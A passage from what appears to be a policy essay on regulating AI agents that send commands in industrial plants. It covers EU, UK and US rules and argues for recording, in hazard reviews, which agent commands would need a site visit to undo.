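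The EU Machinery Regulation applies from January 20, 2027 and could cover equipment such as the transfer pump. The July changes removed most of the AI Act's direct requirements for machinery. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes this as a sector-specific approach. The European Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules, and these must apply by August 2, 2028. Until then, manufacturers must rely mainly on the regulation's general safety requirements.

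Britain regulates AI in plants mainly through existing law. HSE says employers should assess the risks of AI that affects health and safety and control them as they would any other risks. In its *Discipline guidance for assessment of C&I issues in COMAH reports*, HSE expects major-hazard sites to have measures that match IEC 61511 or an equivalent standard. An inspector therefore has grounds to ask how a company reviewed an agent's new model, even without a rule written for AI.

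The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has a process safety rule that requires written procedures for managing changes to a covered process, including its technology. An AI update that affects control of the process could reasonably count as such a change. However, the rule exempts remote sites that workers visit only periodically, which would probably include the heater station. The exemption makes sense for protecting workers, since they are seldom there, but recovery also takes longest at these sites. The Center for Chemical Process Safety, the industry body behind the LOPA textbooks, publishes guidance but can't impose requirements.

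### Whether to require classification by recoverability

None of these rules or guidance documents requires a company to classify an agent's commands by recoverability.

One reason for a requirement is that ordinary hazard reviews usually treat a burner trip as a successful safeguard, and may not cover who will relight the burner or how many stations could need the same crew. Another is that the company may not bear the full cost, as the Merrimack Valley accident showed. A regulator could inspect the register and test one entry with an unannounced drill, which is easier than judging whether an AI model is trustworthy.

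The main objection to the classification is that much of it repeats what engineers already know from hazard studies, LOPA worksheets, safety specifications and change reviews. If a site has 2,000 values that software can change, and each takes half an hour to classify, the work takes 1,000 hours that might be better spent testing trips. The labels could also give false confidence, because engineers may disagree about them, as happened with Waghmare and Sufi's labels for software tools.

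A broad requirement would probably do more harm than good now, because nobody has shown that these labels reduce accidents. It seems reasonable to require that the existing hazard review state, for each command an agent can send, whether undoing it could require a visit, who would go and how long they would have. Commands that need a visit would also require a drill.

At the heater station, that adds six rows to a review the company should be doing anyway. The other 19 stations could reuse most of the text, with their own travel times and spare parts. A company that gave its agent access to all 2,000 values would have far more work, most of which it could avoid by giving the agent fewer commands.
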